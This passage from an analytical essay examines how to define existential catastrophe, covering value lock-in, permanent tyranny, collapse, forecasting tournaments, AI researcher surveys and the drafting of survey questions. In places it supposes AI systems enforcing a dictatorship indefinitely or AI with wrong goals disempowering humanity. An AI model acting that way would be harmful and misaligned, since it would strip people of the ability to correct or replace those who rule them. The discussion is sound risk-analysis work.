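| No chance of ending | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| At least a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years | Counts | Counts, but only just (90.4%) |
| At least a 50% chance of lasting 10,000 years | Counts | Doesn't count (37%) |
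| At least a 90% chance of lasting 1 million years | Counts | Doesn't count (practically zero) |

Even the phrase "expected to last 8,000 years" is ambiguous. The regime with a 1% chance of ending per century fits the phrase if "expected" refers to its average duration, but not if it means the regime is more likely than not to last that long.

Definitions based on expected value also face this issue. Ord told Fitch that humanity would have about a million years left if it lasted as long as a typical species. If years under the regime are worth nothing and later years are as good as they would have been without it, a regime that lasts 10,000 years on average destroys about 1% of the future's expected value, which is not a "large fraction". Yet it has a 60% chance of lasting longer than 5,000 years, roughly the length of recorded history. Many people would call that an existential catastrophe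 if they were asked to live through it, but they might change their minds after considering the other 990,000 years.

Caplan's 5% estimate used a threshold of 1,000 years, so it can't be used to answer a question about a million years. A hurried reader could easily treat answers to both questions as estimates of "permanent totalitarianism".

The chance that bad rule ends may also change over time. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests that short periods of entrenchment can turn into longer ones, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". For example, leaders who are secure for a decade can use that time to develop the means of staying secure for a century.

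A hypothetical regime has a 10% chance of ending in its first century, and the chance halves in every century after that. The probability that it never ends is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81%. This regime is ten times as likely to end in its first century as the one with a constant 1% chance, but it is much more likely to be permanent. A definition based only on how secure a government is today would wrongly rank the 1% regime as the more permanent of the two.

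### When nobody knows about the lock-in

In Greaves's secret lock-in case, people reasonably hope to overthrow a regime that advanced AI has already made permanent. The case is a problem for definitions that depend on what people have reason to believe.

Suppose a free future is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth 0. After the takeover, public evidence suggests a 10% chance that the regime is permanent and a 90% chance that it will soon fall, so expected value drops only from 100 to 90. Years later, someone leaks proof of the lock-in and expected value falls to 0, which makes the leak look like the catastrophe.

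Greaves traces this to how one updates the probabilities. Conditioning on an event means working out what we should believe once we learn it has happened. Learning of the leak should convince us that the regime is permanent, so the leak seems to destroy nearly all expected value. She prefers counterfactual imaging, where we work out what the event would cause. Leaking the proof doesn't make the regime any more permanent, so expected value stays at 90 and the leak doesn't count. She notes that either approach would lead to sensible spending decisions, because nobody could make the leak less likely without also making good news less likely.

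An option-value definition avoids this if it refers to the actual loss of power, which happened at the takeover. A law that refers to what "a reasonable observer would conclude" will not apply to the secret lock-in until after the leak. But officials can only act on evidence, so a law may need both a definition based on the facts and a separate duty to act when there is good evidence that such a loss may occur.

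Greaves also raises a problem about catastrophes that everyone already knows have happened. If a regime locked itself in during 2010, people in 2023 have already taken this into account, so assuming that the takeover happened changes none of their probabilities. Judged by those probabilities, the takeover seems to have caused no loss. She suggests judging it by the probabilities that people had before it happened. Someone drafting a definition can do this by comparing people's chance of changing course after the event with their chance immediately before it.

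### The tyranny and the ban on slavery

The mechanism that Finnveden and colleagues describe would work for a wide variety of values. An AGI could enforce obedience to a dictator for millions of years, or it could enforce a constitution whose only article forbids slavery. Their definition of lock-in, which MacAskill quotes, is also neutral about values. A feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run outcome had been notably uncertain and far fewer outcomes now have a non-trivial probability. Both the dictatorship and the slavery ban meet this definition.

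The tyranny closes off much more than the ban on slavery does, but this difference doesn't separate bad lock-ins from good ones in general, because a bad lock-in can be as narrow as the ban. Suppose that an unbreakable law requires 1% of each generation, chosen by lot, to be slaves, and everything else remains open to change. This law settles one question permanently, just as the ban does, so a definition based only on whether change is possible must classify them alike. If every permanent restriction counts as an existential catastrophe, the ban is one too, and if only restrictions that cover most of life count, the definition excludes a law that enslaves 100 million people in a population of 10 billion.

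*Here Are The Pathways*, an online post on threat models for lock-in, defines lock-in as anything that stays fixed for centuries or longer, "typically a negative element of human culture". The word "typically" makes this a good description of what worries people, but the definition doesn't exclude the ban.

**Counting only the loss of the power to revise** is the solution closest to the original idea of option value. A permanent rule is then an existential catastrophe only if it takes away people's general ability to examine and change how they live. The tyranny does this, while the ban leaves that ability almost intact. Some permanent rules would even protect it. For example, a guarantee of free elections that nobody could repeal removes the option of abolishing elections but keeps many others open. In his 2022 book, MacAskill called this the "lock-in paradox", since we may have to lock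 in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

Hanson warns on Overcoming Bias that a central power strong enough to protect reflection and limit competition between values could itself freeze those values. Caplan has a similar worry about uniting the world against other dangers. The definition can accommodate these worries because it would also apply to the protectors. If a world government created to keep options open became impossible to remove, its permanence could be an existential catastrophe.

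This solution still misses the permanent lottery for slavery if the other 99% remain free to change everything else. It may also produce a false positive. Suppose a ruler can never lose power but is kind and competent, and nearly everyone is content. People have lost the power to revise, but many of them would object to calling this a "catastrophe".

**Adding a list of harms** to permanence deals with both problems. The definition might cover any order that people can't end and under which at least 1% of them are enslaved, tortured, starved or imprisoned for their opinions. It would include the lottery and the brutal tyranny, but not the ban or the kind ruler. The wording is descriptive, and nearly everyone rejects the listed harms. Without the requirement that people can't end the order, the definition would cover much of human history.

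But a list depends on what its writers can foresee. Lawmakers in 1700 would probably have included heresy and left out slavery. Caplan borrows a standard list of totalitarian features from the historian Richard Pipes, including police terror, a single party and central command of the economy. Pipes's list describes twentieth-century regimes well, but a dictatorship over people designed to support it would not need police terror. The list of harms would also miss that dictatorship if its subjects were healthy and content.

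**Accepting one evaluative word** is more flexible. The definition could count any order that people can't end and that makes life "terrible" for a large part of the population. Readers would agree that the brutal tyranny counts, and the word could also cover cruelties nobody has yet imagined. They would disagree about the designed subjects, whose lives feel good to them but would strike many outsiders as degrading. It is also unclear whether a lottery that enslaves one person in a hundred is "terrible for a large part" of the population.

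| Permanent order | Loss of the power to revise | Permanence and listed harms | Permanence and "terrible" lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brutal world tyranny | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Ban on slavery | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Slavery by lot for 1% | Doesn't count | Counts | Depends on what "a large part" means |
| Kind ruler whom nobody can remove | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
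| Dictatorship over designed, contented subjects | Counts if fixing people's wants counts as a loss | Doesn't count | People will disagree |

The loss of the power to revise is probably the best basis for an option-value definition, because it needs no list of approved and forbidden outcomes to explain why a permanent ban on slavery differs from a permanent tyranny. A drafter who worries about narrower cruelties can add a short list of harms, any of which would also meet the definition. This would cover the lottery, but the drafter would have to admit that the ability to change course is not the only thing that matters. The kind ruler would still meet the definition, which some people will welcome because nobody could do anything if the ruler stopped being kind.

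### Lock-in without a ruler

MacAskill also describes ways for a society to lose its ability to change without anyone taking power. People may one day be able to alter their own beliefs precisely, and a religious zealot might choose a certainty that no evidence could shake. Others might face social pressure to make their abhorrence of something permanent. Parents might design children to share the moral views of their time. MacAskill cites Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older generations die off, and worries that moral progress may work the same way. If so, a society that designs its children could entrench its moral mistakes even if everyone acts freely.

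Suppose that in every generation a tenth of the families whose beliefs are still open decide to fix them for all their descendants, and that all families have equally many children. After ten generations, 65% of people have fixed beliefs, and after twenty, 88% do. Because the loss is spread over many generations, a definition that requires a single catastrophic "event" may not cover this case. The definition should refer to "an event or process" and date the catastrophe to when people's chance of changing course falls below the threshold. It also should not require that a person or group took away people's power to change course, because here nobody did.

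Competition could have a similar result. Hanson distinguishes a takeover by an immortal power from a stable universe in which competing groups gradually converge on the fittest values. Nobody chooses those values, and any group that adopts others loses ground. He thinks this would happen much faster if central organisations regulated the competition. Under an option-value definition, the outcome is an existential catastrophe if people can no longer coordinate to escape it, even though each is free to think and speak. Extinction-only definitions exclude it, as do recoverability definitions based on wealth or population.

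Permanent bad rule could also arise in a world with many rulers. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, a summary of MacAskill's argument, suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. Whoever first held a system could then keep it indefinitely, unless they traded it or gave it away. Suppose that 99 of 100 settled systems are free and one is a slave state that the others can't defeat. Most of humanity can still change how it lives, but nobody can help the slaves. Anyone using an option-value definition has to specify whether it applies to humanity as a whole or to every large community within it. If it applies to every large community, the one slave state could be an existential catastrophe even while trillions of people elsewhere were doing well.

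### Bad outcomes that people could reverse

A bad order may last because nobody ends it, even though somebody could. MacAskill regards this as central to lock-in. He rejects defining lock-in as a state that society can't escape, because in many of the cases that worry him, powerful people could change their views and alter society but never will. A tyrant can always resign, so a definition based on recoverability includes these cases only if recoverability requires that the power to change course be widely shared.

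The same question arises when ordinary people have the power. Suppose a regime would fall if a tenth of its subjects refused to work on the same day, but nobody dares to go first. Nothing physical prevents such a strike, but if the chance of organising one were one in a million per century, it would be below any sensible minimum probability.

The definition should depend on how likely people would be to get a major change if most of them wanted it. That chance is high in a free and happy society but tiny under the regime, where nearly everyone already wants change and still can't organise it. Counting any society that is almost certain never to change would be a mistake, because a free and happy society might be almost certain never to bring back slavery, simply because nobody wants to.

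This test gives the wrong answer for people designed to love their dictator, because they could vote the dictator out if they ever wished to. Covering that case requires the separate rule against permanently fixing what people can want. The test also excludes the civilisation that keeps good options and never uses them, provided its people really could close their cruel farms if most of them decided to. Someone who fears that outcome more than a change of government will need a definition that mentions the cruelty.

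## Choosing and drafting a definition for a given use

Drafters can compare the definitions by which test cases each one includes. In the table, "extinction" means no member of *Homo sapiens* is left. "Collapse" follows the 2024 wording from Rosenberg and colleagues, which includes both extinction and a million years of very low output or population. "Lost capacity" means people can never again reflect on their aims and change course. For comparison, the last column applies Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

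| Case | Extinction | Collapse | Lost capacity | Lost expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden extinction | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts on most axiologies |
| Replacement by descendants of another kind | Counts | Counts, unless they descend from us by birth or everyone chose to become digital | Doesn't count if they can reflect | Depends on values |
| Extinction by universal free choice | Counts | Counts | Counts | Depends on values |
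| Permanent subsistence after collapse | Doesn't count | Counts if output or population is low enough | Counts if people can't rebuild | Counts on most axiologies |
| Permanent tyranny | Doesn't count | Doesn't count if the world is rich and populous | Counts | Counts on most axiologies |
| Contented technological plateau | Doesn't count | Doesn't count unless output is very low | Counts only if people couldn't take up new technology | Depends on values |
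| Unbreakable ban on slavery | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Short burst of astronomical suffering | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts if there are enough victims |
| Options kept but never used well | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Probably doesn't count, because no event causes the loss |

A definition can also join several conditions with "or". In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the final condition is the permanent loss of any one of three things: human existence, sufficient civilisational capacity or meaningful agency. The paper calls for keeping these separate when adding up probabilities, which is good practice because readers can't tell from a single figure for all three which outcome the forecasters have in mind.

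### How much the wording changes the estimates

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered questions about both "catastrophe" (more than 10% of humanity dying within five years) and "extinction" (a population below 5,000). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts in relevant fields and "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years.

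| Median estimate for the period to 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The experts' figure for catastrophe is more than three times their figure for extinction, and the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe is nine times theirs. A journalist could accurately quote 20% to alarm readers or 1% to reassure them.

The tournament can't show which group is right, and its experts may not be typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The two headline questions also leave out permanent tyranny and don't distinguish a catastrophe followed by recovery from one that sets humanity back for good.

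Even with a clear definition, people's estimates can depend on how the question is asked. In a related survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. One commenter on the results suspected that the very unlikely examples shown to respondents had more effect than the odds format. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's own participants would be less susceptible, but nobody had tested this on them.

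In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues followed the tournament with a smaller study of AI. They recruited 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned that it would. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

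On the definition that combines extinction with a million-year collapse, the sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The final figures still differ by a factor of about 170. But the researchers also asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years:

- AI causes human extinction, whether by intention, by accident or through misuse.
- AI that pursues the wrong goals causes the human population to fall by half.
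- Human well-being drops below 4 out of 10 because of AI accidents, misuse or wrong goals.

The sceptics' median for at least one of these was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Most of the disagreement had disappeared.

This doesn't show that the definition alone caused the original disagreement, because the researchers changed the period as well as the events. The sceptics spread their probability more evenly over the thousand years than the concerned group, who concentrated it before 2100. But if the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, some 19 times their answer to the narrower question. The wider list of events therefore probably accounts for some of the difference, unless the sceptics expected nearly all the danger to come after 2100.

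The study also can't show what experts in general believe. The researchers chose participants because they disagreed, and staff at the project's funder and people in the effective altruism community suggested the concerned experts. The study is more useful as evidence that people who seem to disagree completely may agree about a different question.

The well-being condition could let drafters include a miserable tyranny without calling it "oppressive". It relies on people's own reports, so observers don't have to agree on what makes a life good. But it would miss a dictatorship over people designed to be content, and frightened subjects might not answer honestly.

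AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, uses a less precise definition. It asks AI researchers for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Its newest results appear in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press article, the team ran the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 2,052 people (about 10%) replied. After removing people who should not have been invited, the team analysed 1,580 responses.

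The median answer to the general question was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the previous edition, which covered 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The median answer to the same question was then 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about an eighth. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a fairly small change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

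Neither edition shows how probable the respondents think extinction is. A researcher who answers 10% might assign 9% to extinction and 1% to disempowerment, or the reverse. The words "similarly" and "severe" also require respondents to judge how bad an outcome is. Someone who thinks a comfortable life under machine rule would be far better than extinction may leave that outcome out of their estimate, while someone who puts more weight on self-government may include it.

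The sample has limits too. Nine out of ten people invited didn't respond, and the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented because those companies now publish less. Knowing how to build AI systems also doesn't make someone good at forecasting their effects over a century. The organisers warn that even experts may be inaccurate about unprecedented events.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objected to the question's framing. The survey's results confirm that framing has some effect, though not an overwhelming one. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

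A larger effect appears elsewhere in the newest edition. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave 2098 for the automation of every occupation. Portfolio notes that the organisers don't know why the answers differ by 56 years. Most readers would expect the two descriptions to refer to nearly the same thing.

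Open-ended questions produce different answers again. Portfolio mentions another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

Answers to an adapted question can also be hard to compare across audiences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people attending an event at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers in 2023. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, but they had also offered ranges instead of a blank space, more than two years had passed, and the audience had chosen to attend, so nobody can tell how much the wording contributed.

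Even "catastrophic" has no standard threshold. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated AI risks on a scale whose top level, "catastrophic", begins at about a million deaths. The tournament's definition of catastrophe requires roughly 800 times as many. The paper also acknowledges that the examples at each level might not be equivalent, since authoritarian lock-in might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths. Such a scale has to compare lost lives with lost freedom, so it reintroduces a value judgement that asking about each separately could avoid.

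### How a chance of catastrophe became a chance of extinction

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century. His definition includes permanent dystopia and unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. Cremer and Kemp complained that the media repeatedly present the figure as the chance of extinction, and the same mistake has since appeared in academic and official work.

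Growiec and Prettner write in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that, according to Ord, "the probability of human extinction by 2100 is about one in six". Ord's estimate covers more than extinction, and in a footnote soon afterwards they quote his broader definition and explain that it includes scenarios with survivors. The date is also wrong, because his estimate runs to around 2120. "P(doom)", the slang term in their title, is similarly ambiguous. They say that people typically use it for the probability of extinction this century, but they also describe AI doom as "human extinction or other dystopian outcomes".

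The other example is a lecture by an Australian minister in May 2026. The Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026) defines extinction as the complete loss of our species, with "No survivors, no recovery, no second act", and then gives Ord's one in six as the odds of "such a catastrophe". The minister later describes the same figure, correctly, as a 17% chance of existential catastrophe. The lecture also allows that a disaster which permanently prevents recovery could belong in the same category as extinction, but it introduces the figure with the definition that covers only extinction.

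This mistake can affect policy. Economists infer the value of a statistical life from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Suppose this value is $10 million. If there is a one-in-six chance that everyone dies over the next century, spread evenly, the annual risk is about 0.18%, and removing it for a year is worth about $18,000 per person. But suppose that only half of the one in six is extinction and the rest is dictatorship that kills few people. The annual risk of death is then about 0.09%, and removing it for a year is worth about $9,000 per person.

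A permanent dictatorship may be as bad as extinction, and a government might reasonably spend as much to prevent it. But the value of a statistical life can't justify that spending, because it measures what people will pay to avoid dying. Anyone who uses this method needs a separate estimate for extinction, and no one can derive it from Ord's one-in-six estimate of total existential risk without knowing how much of that risk he would assign to extinction.

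### Matching the definition to its use

Torres once compared five definitions of existential risk and tentatively concluded that scholars should choose between them according to context. Torres preferred a definition based on human extinction or the collapse of civilisation for the public. Torres thought that a significant loss of expected value might be the most effective definition for establishing the study of existential risk as a serious academic field.

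Torres is right that no definition suits every purpose. But if researchers estimate the chance of a large loss of expected value, and then tell the public that "existential risk" means extinction or collapse, people will read the estimate as the chance of extinction or collapse. That is more or less what happened to Ord's figure. Researchers can safely use different definitions only if they give each one a different name or always state the definition with the number.

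**Forecasting surveys** need neutral verdicts most, because organisers combine answers from people with different values. Questions about extinction and collapse meet this need well. A question about lost capacity is harder to resolve, but it covers something respondents may fear more. In the newest AI Impacts survey, roughly 70% of researchers thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. These answers measure concern, not probability, and the authoritarian control need not be permanent. But a survey limited to extinction would leave out a danger that many respondents take seriously.

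**Statutes** have to apply before the event, so they should refer to its probability and name the body that estimates it. Extinction and unrecoverable collapse are suitable triggers, but the statute should name them separately and state the threshold for each. The level of probability that triggers a duty may matter less than people expect. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

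If a statute leaves out permanent tyranny, an agency may support protective measures that make it more likely. Cremer and Kemp discuss the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which Bostrom uses to argue for extreme surveillance and policing to prevent certain disasters, and they warn that an authoritarian state could co-opt such a system. An agency with a duty to reduce only the risk of extinction would have to consider the lives the system might save, but not the chance that it would make a government impossible to remove. Legislators could add a duty to assess whether a protective measure weakens people's power to replace their rulers, without having to call that loss an existential catastrophe.

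**Public communication** should name the event in ordinary words, such as "everyone dies" or "industrial civilisation collapses and never returns". Experiments published in 2019 by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber suggest why the word "extinction" may not convey what its users intend. The researchers asked roughly 2,500 people in Britain and the United States to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most participants thought extinction was the worst outcome, but only about a quarter thought the difference between 80% and 100% dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying. Parfit, who posed a similar question with 99% in place of 80%, agreed with the minority.

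More participants found extinction uniquely bad when the species was zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. The same happened when the researchers told them to consider the long-term consequences, or said that humanity would otherwise reach a utopian future. The researchers concluded that people normally focus on the immediate deaths. Cremer and Kemp, who cite the work, stress that the results depend heavily on framing.

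Many participants in these experiments changed their judgement when the researchers mentioned the future. A campaigner who says "extinction" while thinking of trillions of lost lives therefore can't assume that the audience is thinking of them too, and should mention them if the campaign depends on them. The experiments don't show that most people reject the importance of future generations, both because so many participants changed their judgement and because the questions were brief and hypothetical.

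**Research programmes** have more freedom, because they don't need a single threshold. Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject into four fields:

- Extinction ethics considers how good or bad human extinction would be.
- Existential ethics considers the ethics of different forms of society, both now and in the distant future.
- The study of catastrophic risks examines what causes global catastrophes and how probable they are.
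- The study of extinction risks examines what makes extinction more probable, including global catastrophes that don't kill everyone directly.

Cremer and Kemp regard extinction ethics and existential ethics as mainly philosophical, and think scientific risk analysis is better suited to studying catastrophes and extinction. Under this division, a team could estimate the chance that a nuclear war would kill everyone without first agreeing on how much future generations matter. They accept that the fields would sometimes have to work together, for example when deciding whether a preventive measure is proportionate. For existential ethics, they suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value would reject, which should be easier to agree on than humanity's potential.

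They also object to the question "Is climate change an existential risk?" because it encourages researchers to look for a single hazard that could kill everyone by itself. They would instead ask how much climate change adds to the probability of extinction, including by making societies more vulnerable to other disasters. This works only if "extinction" has a fixed meaning, so their proposal needs the same kind of drafting as an extinction-only definition.

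Greaves proposes nearly the opposite, which is to keep the concept evaluative and describe only the individual scenarios in neutral terms. In daily work the two proposals might look much the same, because under either one some people would model nuclear winter and others would discuss how bad it would be.

The difference matters for permanent tyranny. Under Cremer and Kemp's division, existential ethics would cover whether such a tyranny is bad, but neither empirical field clearly covers how likely it is, because it need not involve mass death. Under Greaves's proposal, its badness is enough to put it on the research agenda. A programme could keep the advantages of both by adopting the four fields and adding a fifth, on what could make a political order permanent.

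### Drafting a survey question

The following example is a question about the period up to the end of 2100. It has separate clauses for extinction, collapse and loss of the ability to correct course. It leaves out the phrase "existential catastrophe" so that respondents don't substitute a definition they already know. Each clause starts as a simple version, which is then revised to fix its faults.

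**The extinction clause** could begin as "Humanity goes extinct by 2100." A better version settles who counts, how many survivors are allowed and how far the process must have gone:

> On 31 December 2100, fewer than 5,000 members of *Homo sapiens* are alive, on Earth or anywhere else.

The threshold makes the answers roughly comparable with those from the tournament, and a follow-up question can cover successors. A virus that sterilises everyone in 2095 doesn't meet this clause, because billions of people would still be alive five years later.

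The clause might fail to resolve because the survivors are too scattered for anyone to count, or because nobody is left to record the result. By 2100, people might also have changed their genes so much that biologists disagree about whether they still belong to the species.

**The collapse clause** could begin as "Civilisation collapses and never recovers." Electricity is a convenient yardstick, because survivors could observe it more easily than GDP, and a world without it would also have lost most modern industry and medicine. The revised clause has two parts:

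> (a) At least 5,000 people are alive on 31 December 2100, but no community of more than 100,000 people has electricity for at least four hours on most days. (b) If (a) is true, no community of that size has electricity for that long on most days at any time in the following 1,000 years, whether because people haven't rebuilt or because they have died out.

Respondents give a probability for (a), then a probability for (b) assuming (a) is true, and the organisers multiply the two. Someone who answers 2% and 10% has given unrecoverable collapse a probability of 0.2%. If the organisers asked only about the combined event, the same person might picture the collapse vividly, forget about the thousand years, and answer 2%.

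The last words of (b) cover a collapse that ends in early extinction, a case the 2024 wording left unclear. The clause would also include contented villagers who had given up electricity. Adding a test of whether they could restore it would exclude them, but observers would then have to judge an ability that nobody was using. Hardly anyone expects the whole world to give up electricity voluntarily by 2100, so this false positive is probably worth accepting to keep the clause simple.

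Part (a) might fail to resolve because survivors on one continent don't know whether a city on another still has power. Part (b) could resolve early if people rebuild, but it can't resolve in favour of permanent collapse until 3100, and by then the original records may have disappeared. For most respondents, then, (b) is a way of stating a belief that nobody will ever be able to score.

**The course-correction clause** could begin as "Humanity permanently loses the ability to change course." One possible revision specifies which changes matter, who must be able to make them and how small a chance is too small:

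> On 31 December 2100, at least 5,000 people are alive, and more than 90% of them live under rulers, institutions or machines that they and their descendants have less than a 5% chance of replacing in the next 1,000 years, even if most of them want to. The outcome also counts if someone has permanently made more than 90% of people unable to want a replacement.

This clause covers a rich tyranny but not an unbreakable ban on slavery, because people under the ban can still replace their government. It doesn't cover today's dictatorships, because few observers would give them a 95% chance of lasting a thousand years. It also excludes a regime with a constant 1% chance of ending each century, because that regime has a 9.6% chance of ending within a thousand years. It does cover a kind ruler whom nobody can remove, unless the drafter adds a list of harms.

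The main difficulty is deciding whether the clause has come true. No one can measure a 5% chance directly, and a regime could conceal how secure it is. The organisers could appoint a panel to give a verdict in 2100, but a tyranny might control the panel or abolish it. Suppose a respondent thinks that lock-in has a 5% chance of happening. If it does happen, there is only a one-in-ten chance that the panel will be free to say so. If it doesn't, there is a 2% chance that the panel will wrongly announce it. The probability of a positive verdict is:

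0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.024

A respondent who thinks the probability of lock-in is 5% should therefore put the probability of a positive verdict at only 2.4%, and about four-fifths of that comes from false alarms. The survey should ask for the probability of the lock-in itself, even though there is then no reliable way to resolve the clause.

Organisers who do use a panel should report the results as forecasts of its verdict. A discussion of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes a report that initially failed to do this. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked experts what share of the panel would later say that AI progress most closely resembled a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. Its report first presented that figure as the probability of the scenario, and the Institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

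Questions about earlier events can give some evidence about who forecasts well. The survey could ask, for example, whether any government will, by 2040, give an AI system control of its police that no person can legally withdraw. But the answers may not settle much. In the 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the answer to one of their most useful questions about the years to 2030 would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between sceptics and concerned participants.

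The clauses can also overlap, because warlords might hold permanent power in a world without electricity. The instructions should tell respondents to count each future only once, under the first clause it meets in full, checking extinction, then collapse, then lost course correction. Each person's three probabilities then add up to the probability that at least one of the outcomes occurs. Respondents should be able to enter very small percentages, and the survey can show the equivalent odds beside them, such as "1 in 1,000" for 0.1%.

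The organisers should report each clause separately, and calculate the total for each person before taking the median. Suppose that three people give these answers:

| Respondent | Extinction | Collapse | Lost course correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1% | 1% | 12% |
| B | 1% | 10% | 1% | 12% |
| C | 1% | 1% | 10% | 12% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% | 12% |

Adding the three medians gives 3%, although all three respondents believe the total is 12%. Publishing only the total would hide that they fear different things, and publishing only the separate medians would make them look much less worried than they are.
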